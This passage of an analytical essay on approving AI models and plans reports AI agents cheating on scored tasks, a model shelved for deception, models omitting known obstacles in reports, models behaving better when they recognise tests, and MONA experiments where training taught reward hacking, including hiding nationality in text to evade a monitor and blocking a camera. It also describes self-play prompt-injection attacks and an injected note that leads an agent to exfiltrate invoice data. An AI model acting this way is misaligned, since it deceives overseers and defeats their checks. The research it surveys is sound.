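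A language model also has a maximum input length. With 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per input, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. If the sampling seed is fixed and the answers have limited length, checking every input would take a finite time, though no computer could do it. Kang and Kim concede the same about real machines. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to it. But they argue that nobody can check that many states, and that some will always remain untested.

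That is true in practice, but the conclusion then depends on the size of the search rather than on Turing's theorem. With bounded inputs and outputs, "this model never fails" is a coNP claim, like the claims about aircraft networks that Reluplex tested. Some of those were proved despite the huge number of cases. Nobody has a comparable proof for any of today's language models, which are vastly larger, but Turing's theorem doesn't rule one out.

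The other disagreement is about what an approval needs. Kang and Kim call a claim "assured" only if a formal proof of it is available, so by definition there are no degrees of assurance, and a clean record of 300 runs assures only those 300 runs. Someone who approves a model at a 1% failure rate isn't asking for a proof, and for that purpose the same record is good evidence if the tests resemble the intended use. Kang and Kim's argument is strongest against people who treat a clean record as protection from attackers, because attackers look for the inputs that the tests left out.

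Kang and Kim recommend building systems that contain agents so that a proof of safety exists before deployment. They point out that even this leaves some risk:

- The program that checks the proof may have a bug. In 2026, developers fixed four such bugs in the proof checker Lean, all of which AI had helped to find.
- The axioms behind the proof may contradict one another, which would make anything provable.
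- The formal definition of a violation may not match what people mean by one.
- The deployed system may differ from the mathematical model of it. Kang and Kim place the July failure here, because the real sandbox had a capability that the tests hadn't taken into account.

Someone can at least try to define "escape" precisely for a sandbox. Finding a formula that expresses "this model never deceives its user" is much harder, so a proof about a language model would probably cover only narrower failures.

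### Rates of cheating and deception

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by fooling the program that scores them. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
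|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Every row, including the first, refutes "this model never cheats". What else a row refutes depends on its margin of error. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. On these scenarios, the result counts against the claim that it cheats at most 1% of the time, supports the claim that it cheats at most 10% of the time, and doesn't settle whether it cheats at most 5% of the time. The figures don't measure how often a model cheats in everyday work, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios and real users bring different tasks.

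A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's system card for the two models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its behavior in tests no longer represents its behavior in real use, and a larger sample of tests doesn't correct the error.

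OpenAI has also rejected a model of its own. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The rejected claim was that this version met OpenAI's standard. The evidence against that claim was a *level* of deception, which is evidence about a rate. A single deceptive answer would probably not have been enough, judging by the model that OpenAI did release seven weeks later.

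That model was GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they refuse. It released the models with these results in print, so the approval can't have meant that they never mislead a user or that they never give in to a jailbreak. A transcript of GPT-6.2 Astra leaving out a known obstacle would confirm what the system card reported.

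### An attacker trained by self-play

Testing a model against the bar for effort requires a capable attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections by playing against other models. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Against a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders. Training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

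OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to test it. For one test, the researchers ranked a set of attacks by their average success over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld whole datasets and one field, software work by agents, from training and used them for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these evaluations, and 89% in the best one. In a separate test where GPT-Red attacked each model afresh, its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any earlier model tested. In a set of attacks written by people, only one was recorded as succeeding against GPT-5.6, and that turned out to be a grading error.

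OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 is its most robust model yet against prompt injection, and these results support that comparison. They also refute a claim OpenAI did not make, that GPT-5.6 never follows an injected instruction. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

The results are weaker evidence of how much effort an attack takes. If each attempt succeeded 4% of the time, independently of the others, 17 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some targets are harder than others, so the researchers also recorded how success grew with the number of attempts. The effort needed also depends on the attacker's strength. On ten tasks against an agent built on a smaller model, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones, then stopped making progress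 while GPT-Red solved harder ones. A company that had tested only with GPT-5.5 would have overestimated the effort needed. GPT-Red's results have the same limitation, because a better attacker may need even less effort, as successive versions of KataGo showed.

The test that found an attack rate below 4% also left out the protections that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so it tested a different policy from the one customers use. Wallace and colleagues note that leaving out these protections makes the measured rate higher than a real attacker would achieve.

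People differ as much as programs do, so anyone making a claim about effort has to specify whose effort they mean. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages in attempts to break 26 models. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once.

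### What forty failed attempts support

Some release claims concern what a model could do over repeated attempts. For example, a developer might claim that an agent has at most a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task within a set number of attempts. Since complete successes are rare, testers often divide such a task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what testers can conclude if every attempt fails.

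They apply their method to a test from 2024 in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If an agent had the same chance p of passing each milestone, it would fail all forty attempts with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This falls to 2.5% at

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 0.0881.

At 97.5% confidence, the record therefore doesn't rule out an agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time. If each attempt is at a single milestone, what such an agent could achieve in B attempts depends on what happens after a failure.

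Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the start. It then has to pass four milestones in a row, which has probability p⁴ ≈ 0.0000602. There are B − 3 places in a series of B attempts where such a run could begin, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × 0.0000602,

which stays below 1 in 100 up to B = 169. A more exact, computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.

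If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. The chance of that is about 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the same forty failures now support the 1-in-100 claim for only 10 attempts.

The gap widens for larger claims. To support a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester would need about 1,200 failed attempts if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they don't. An approval based on a clean record therefore has to cover the model's surroundings too. An operator who deletes an agent's files after each failure may be able to make the 1,200 figure apply, if nothing else carries over between attempts.

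Both calculations also assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this assumption. Suppose an agent finds the right approach in 1% of its campaigns and then passes every milestone. Tested from a fresh start, it would pass each of two milestones 1% of the time. If attempts were independent, it would pass both in two attempts 0.01% of the time, but it does so 1% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite earlier research in which milestone tests could understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

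### When a transcript can't be replayed

A transcript refutes the claim that a model never does something only if the approved version produced it. The counter program could play its lost game again to confirm the loss. With a language model, a replay can fail for several reasons even if the transcript is genuine.

Sampling is the simplest reason a failure may be hard to reproduce. If a model fails on a given input once in 1,000 runs, someone who tries the input 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. They would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A recorded seed would fix the random choices, but many users of commercial models can't set or see the seed.

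A user may be able to set the system to always take the most probable token, which removes the deliberate randomness. The answers can still vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. A server processes many people's requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds the terms of a long sum. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the system picks, and with it the rest of the answer. Other people's requests can therefore affect a user's answer unless the software always adds in the same order, which usually makes it slower.

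Tool use also makes an agent's run harder to replay, because a website may have changed or someone may have edited a file since the original run. A tester can record every response from the tools and feed the recordings back to the agent, but there will be no recording for a request that the agent didn't make the first time. A simulated tool can answer new requests, but the tester then learns how the agent behaves with the simulation, which may differ from how it behaves with the real tool.

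Often only the developer can settle the matter, because only the developer has the logs and knows which instructions and classifiers were active. Reliable logs of one failure are enough to refute a claim that the model never fails in that way, even if the failure doesn't happen again. Claims about rates depend much less on exact replays, since a tester can repeat the whole experiment and compare the totals, as with the statistical witnesses against poker programs. The tester still needs access to the same version, which outsiders lose when the developer withdraws a hosted model.

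### Approving updates in advance

Versions change quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI updated two models without renaming them and published new safety results in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Later that month it released GPT-6.1 Terra with the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI considers whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or if a new integration increases the risk. As with KataGo's patches, tests of the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the relevant behavior has stayed the same.

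The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some updates to a medical device before they exist. The manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the procedure for developing, testing and installing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the procedure. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices with AI software in December 2024.

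Imagine software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. Such a plan approves a whole set V of versions. If the bar is "never", the claim is

∀v in V ∀x : version v does not fail on input x

The claim has two quantifiers, but both are "for every", so one version and one input are still enough to refute it. The evidence must also show that the plan permitted the version, which is easy if the plan's tests are explicit and the test images are available. The manufacturer need not have installed that version. If a version passes the required test but misses fractures in all images from one common scanner, it refutes the claim that every version passing the test is safe, and it shows that the test needs images from that scanner.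 Refuting a claim about rates requires one permitted version and a sample of its results.

Developers sometimes defend a release differently, by promising to correct whatever goes wrong. "Every failure can be fixed in time" has the form

∀x₁ ∃v₁ ∀x₂ ∃v₂ … : total harm stays below the limit

where x₁ is a failure of the first version, v₁ is an update that responds to it, x₂ is a failure of the updated version, and so on. The alternation is back. A recorded failure doesn't refute this claim, because the claim allows for failures. Even a fix that came too late doesn't refute it, since a different fix might have been ready sooner. A critic would have to show that, whatever updates the developer chose, new failures would follow quickly enough to push the harm past the limit. Confirming the claim is no easier. SecureBio's test records a single round, in which one failure led to one successful correction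 before the release, and says nothing about the failures that users might find in the corrected version.

A developer can avoid the alternation by committing to a fixed procedure for choosing updates. The claim is then that *this procedure* keeps the harm below the limit, whatever failures occur. The claim no longer needs a "there is" for the updates, because the procedure determines them, just as a program determines its moves. One documented case in which the developer followed the procedure and the harm still exceeded the limit would refute the claim. The FDA's plans only partly fix the procedure, since they specify the steps for retraining and testing but leave the engineers some choices within those steps.

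## Approving one output or plan

Users of a released model approve individual outputs rather than a whole version. They might approve a code change, a recommendation or the first step of a plan. These approvals involve different claims, even when the same model produced everything.

### A code change, a recommendation and a first step

A finished piece of code is a fixed policy, because it determines an output for every input. If the specification is clear, "this code is correct" is a policy claim. Suppose an AI writes a function to recognize leap years, and the function returns "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4. It gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024, but the wrong one for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. That one input refutes the claim that the code is correct, regardless of which model wrote it.

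People can trust such code too readily. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers treating test results as guarantees of correct code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident, and some saw the evidence of a defect but misread it.

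A claim that a recommendation is the best available is harder to judge. One cheaper ticket refutes "This is the cheapest flight," because anyone can compare two prices. To refute "Taking this job is your best option," a critic has to name another job and show how it would turn out, because the value of either job depends on what happens later and how the person responds.

The first step of a long plan has the same difficulty even when nobody compares it with anything, because its merit depends on later events and on choices not yet made.

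### Three ambulances and four towns

An AI system plans the work of three ambulances that serve the towns A, B, C and D. The towns lie in that order along one road, each ten minutes' drive from the next. The system proposes to start by stationing the ambulances in A, B and C. In each of the next three weeks, one emergency call comes from one of the four towns. A dispatcher sends one ambulance, which then stays in the town that called. An ambulance already in that town needs no driving time.

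Call the start *safe* if the dispatcher can keep the total driving time for the three calls to 30 minutes, wherever the calls come from. With e for a call and r for the response, this is a position claim:

∀e₁ ∃r₁ ∀e₂ ∃r₂ ∀e₃ ∃r₃ : the total is at most 30 minutes

Now suppose the system also supplies a response table that fixes which ambulance to send after every possible series of calls. The table has 4 entries for the first week, 16 for the second and 64 for the third, 84 in all. The claim about the table is a policy claim:

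∀e₁ ∀e₂ ∀e₃ : the table keeps the total to at most 30 minutes

Nearly every entry sends the ambulance already in town or, if there is none, one from a neighboring town. But one entry is wrong. If D calls, then C, then D again, the table answers the third call with the ambulance from A. The drives are C to D (10 minutes), D back to C (10 minutes) and A to D (30 minutes). They total 50 minutes, which refutes the table, and anyone can check this by adding the three times. None of the other 63 possible series of calls refutes it. The start is still safe, because the dispatcher could have sent the ambulance from C in the third week.

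Confirming that the start is safe takes a strategy with 64 lines, one for each series of calls, but a short argument covers them all. When the ambulances are in three different towns, only one town has none, and a neighboring town can send one in ten minutes. The ambulances are then in three different towns again, so three calls never take more than 30 minutes.

With a limit of 20 minutes, the start is no longer safe. The refutation is a strategy that always places the next call in a town without an ambulance. The dispatcher has three choices in each of three weeks, so there are 3³ = 27 lines. Every response takes at least 10 minutes and leaves some town without an ambulance for the next call, so all 27 lines end with a total of at least 30 minutes.

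As in the counter game, no fixed list of calls could replace this strategy, because a dispatcher who knew all three calls in advance could always stay within 20 minutes. For example, if the list were D, D, D, the only drive would be the first.

| | First step with a response table | First step alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting the claim | one series of calls | a strategy of 27 lines |
| Confirming the claim | 64 series of calls | a strategy of 64 lines |

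Requiring the table therefore turns a position claim into a policy claim. Confirming the claim still takes 64 checks, but a critic now needs only one line to refute it.

### When nobody can write the table

The table grows quickly, from about 1.4 million entries for ten weeks of calls to about 2.7 × 10³¹ for a year. A rule can sometimes replace the table, as "send the nearest ambulance" does here, but some situations probably have no short perfect rule. Real events also aren't limited to a list of four. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures, because developers build agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions.

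Users can also write a policy that leaves some cases to be decided later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action, and another decided only the cases that an AI reviewer referred to them. The third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

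Of the 140 rules the rule writers wrote, 114 were "ask" rules. An "ask" rule leaves the response open, so it doesn't remove a "there is" from the claim. When asked, the rule writers approved 133 of 199 actions that went beyond the task, or 67%. People who decided every action approved 40%. Even counting the actions blocked by "never" rules, the rule writers stopped less overreach than the people who decided every action. Yan compared the three designs only as a whole, so it isn't clear why the rule writers approved more. Some of the rule writers also joined after random assignment had ended.

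Plans often leave later responses to the agent. A plan may say only that the agent will handle problems as they arise, in which case those responses come from a policy that the approver can't read. Confirming that they will be good takes the kind of evidence that supports releasing a model version. A detailed written plan helps only if the agent follows it.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, change the code, and validate the change. Agents were free to ignore the plan, and GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test. Agents fixed more bugs when they followed the standard plan, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. The four language models in the study are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates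 may differ for newer models.

Under the grading instructions in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), the evaluator should judge an agent against its revised plan if the agent explicitly changes course. This fairly measures whether agents do what they declare, but an agent could get a perfect score for carrying out a plan that no person had approved.

Even a single action can hide a long plan. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

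### What approvers notice

Approvers may also miss evidence they could have checked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes the same tendency among software practitioners, who clicked through familiar requests out of habit, fatigue or time pressure.

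People seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. According to Anthropic, users of the agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission requests. These rates don't show whether users rejected the right plans.

Some dangerous actions look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

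In their experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about such requests:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| The exact action | 43.3% |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% |

The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A record can contain facts about the past, but not the later choices a plan depends on.

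In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners to learn how developers review plans. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through with little review. Five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One had received a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

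Felder and colleagues built a tool that makes the agent list its assumptions and the evidence for each. Every phase of a plan ends with checks, each of which gives a command and its expected result where possible. A failed check refutes a specific claim, such as "the old records still load after this phase". In a trial with 16 developers, participants reported more control over the agent's intended work than with ordinary planning tools, but they took longer to review it.

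More control doesn't guarantee better judgment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a display that also stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

An approver has to foresee less when actions are reversible. If the dispatcher could return every ambulance to its starting town after one week, approving the start would commit the service to one call instead of three. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is reversible.

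### Training agents on approval of each step

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take the action they expect an overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The overseer can rate an action without writing out a strategy for everything that might follow. But the agent has no reason to play a good chess move if the overseer can't see why it is good. An agent that searches widely for high ratings may also find actions that the overseer rates too highly.

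Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. A hack that takes several steps is hard to notice, because no single step earns the reward on its own. Their method changes what training maximizes at each step:

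Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without looking at what actually happens. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

Three experiments compared the two objectives. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

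In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewrite alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the model's performance.

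The third experiment used a simple grid world where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could score with both, but the MONA agent didn't.

In another test on loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary, and the hacking returned. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks good in advance, which requires foresight from the overseer.

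They discuss several assumptions the overseer could make about what happens after the step. In the most cautious option, the overseer asks, "If I took over after this step, would it help me finish?" The later responses then all come from one policy, the overseer's own, as they would from a response table. This rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out. They expect that it will often be right for the overseer to estimate how useful the step is if the agent continues instead. This allows better plans, but the overseer has to estimate the value of a position without knowing what the agent will do from there.

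MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits inside one step, such as a program that stores the expected answers to the tests, so developers have to keep steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. An agent trained with MONA would also probably not learn good moves that the overseer has no reason to approve of. One example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a mistake and later judged it brilliant.

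### One line of argument in place of a tree

An overseer who can't foresee enough to judge a plan might get help from a second AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems argue for competing answers before a human judge. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, though the case for either destination depends on every possible argument and reply.

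In the ambulance plan, Alice claims that the starting position keeps the total to 20 minutes, and Bob denies it. Bob then names a town three times, and Alice sends an ambulance each time. If Bob always names a town without an ambulance, the total is at least 30 minutes whatever Alice does. The judge only has to add three numbers to see that Bob wins. The judge can check this one line instead of all 27 because Bob could have answered any other choice by Alice too.

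If Bob argues badly, the same debate misleads the judge. For example, Bob might call from D three times. Alice sends the ambulance from C, the total is 10 minutes, and she wins with a false claim. Alice can also lose when her claim is true. If she defends the 30-minute limit but sends the ambulance from A to answer a first call from D, Bob can win by calling from A next. The line is good evidence about the tree only if both sides argue well, and the judge can't tell from the line alone whether they did.

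*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes debates in which one side writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single step that it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. With perfect debaters, the judge needs to read at most about log₂ 1,000,000 + 3 ≈ 23 bits for a computation with a million elementary steps. But if the second debater can't find the error, the judge checks the wrong step or none at all.

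Real debaters may well be unable to find the error in an argument. In an *obfuscated argument*, a dishonest debater divides an easy question into many hard ones, and the opponent may know that there is an error but be unable to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If she can't, Bob wins.

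Suppose Alice's case for a code change rests on 100 smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 99% probability of being true. If he treats them as independent, he gets a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% that all 100 are true. Alice can't show that any of his estimates is unreasonable, so her argument fails even though Bob never found the error.

The protocol can also reject a correct argument. If all 100 claims were true, each of Bob's estimates would be only one percentage point too low, which may be too little for Alice to exploit. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences. Several overlapping tests of the same code could form a stable argument, because doubt about one test would matter less. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in how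 an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

These results assume a reliable judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the experimental evidence on debate as mixed. Debates help judges who lack information that the debaters have, but otherwise judges don't consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that a safety argument based on debate needs further assumptions, including how training converges and how widely the debaters explore.

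### Approving what is good enough

Most people who approve a plan don't ask whether it is the best one. They ask whether it is good enough, which is often much easier to confirm. The ambulance service could choose among 20 starts, counting those that put two or three ambulances in one town. None of them can guarantee a total below 30 minutes, because every start leaves some town without an ambulance. Proving that A, B and C is a best start takes the 64 lines that establish its 30-minute guarantee, plus 27 lines for each of the other 19 starts to show that it can't guarantee less. That makes

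64 + 19 × 27 = 577 lines.

Someone who only wants a guarantee of 30 minutes can skip the other starts and check 64 lines.

But those 64 lines still need a suitable response after every call. In the formula that Irving and colleagues use for debates, "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a yes-or-no test. Relaxing the test from 20 minutes to 30 makes the claim about the start true but doesn't change the sequence of "there is" and "for every".

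The alternation also remains if the plan only needs a high chance of success. When the calls come at random, the plan becomes a game against nature in Papadimitriou's sense, and the dispatcher still chooses each response after seeing the call.

A low enough bar does make the later choices irrelevant. No drive between these towns takes more than 30 minutes, so the dispatcher could send any ambulance to any call and still meet a 90-minute limit.
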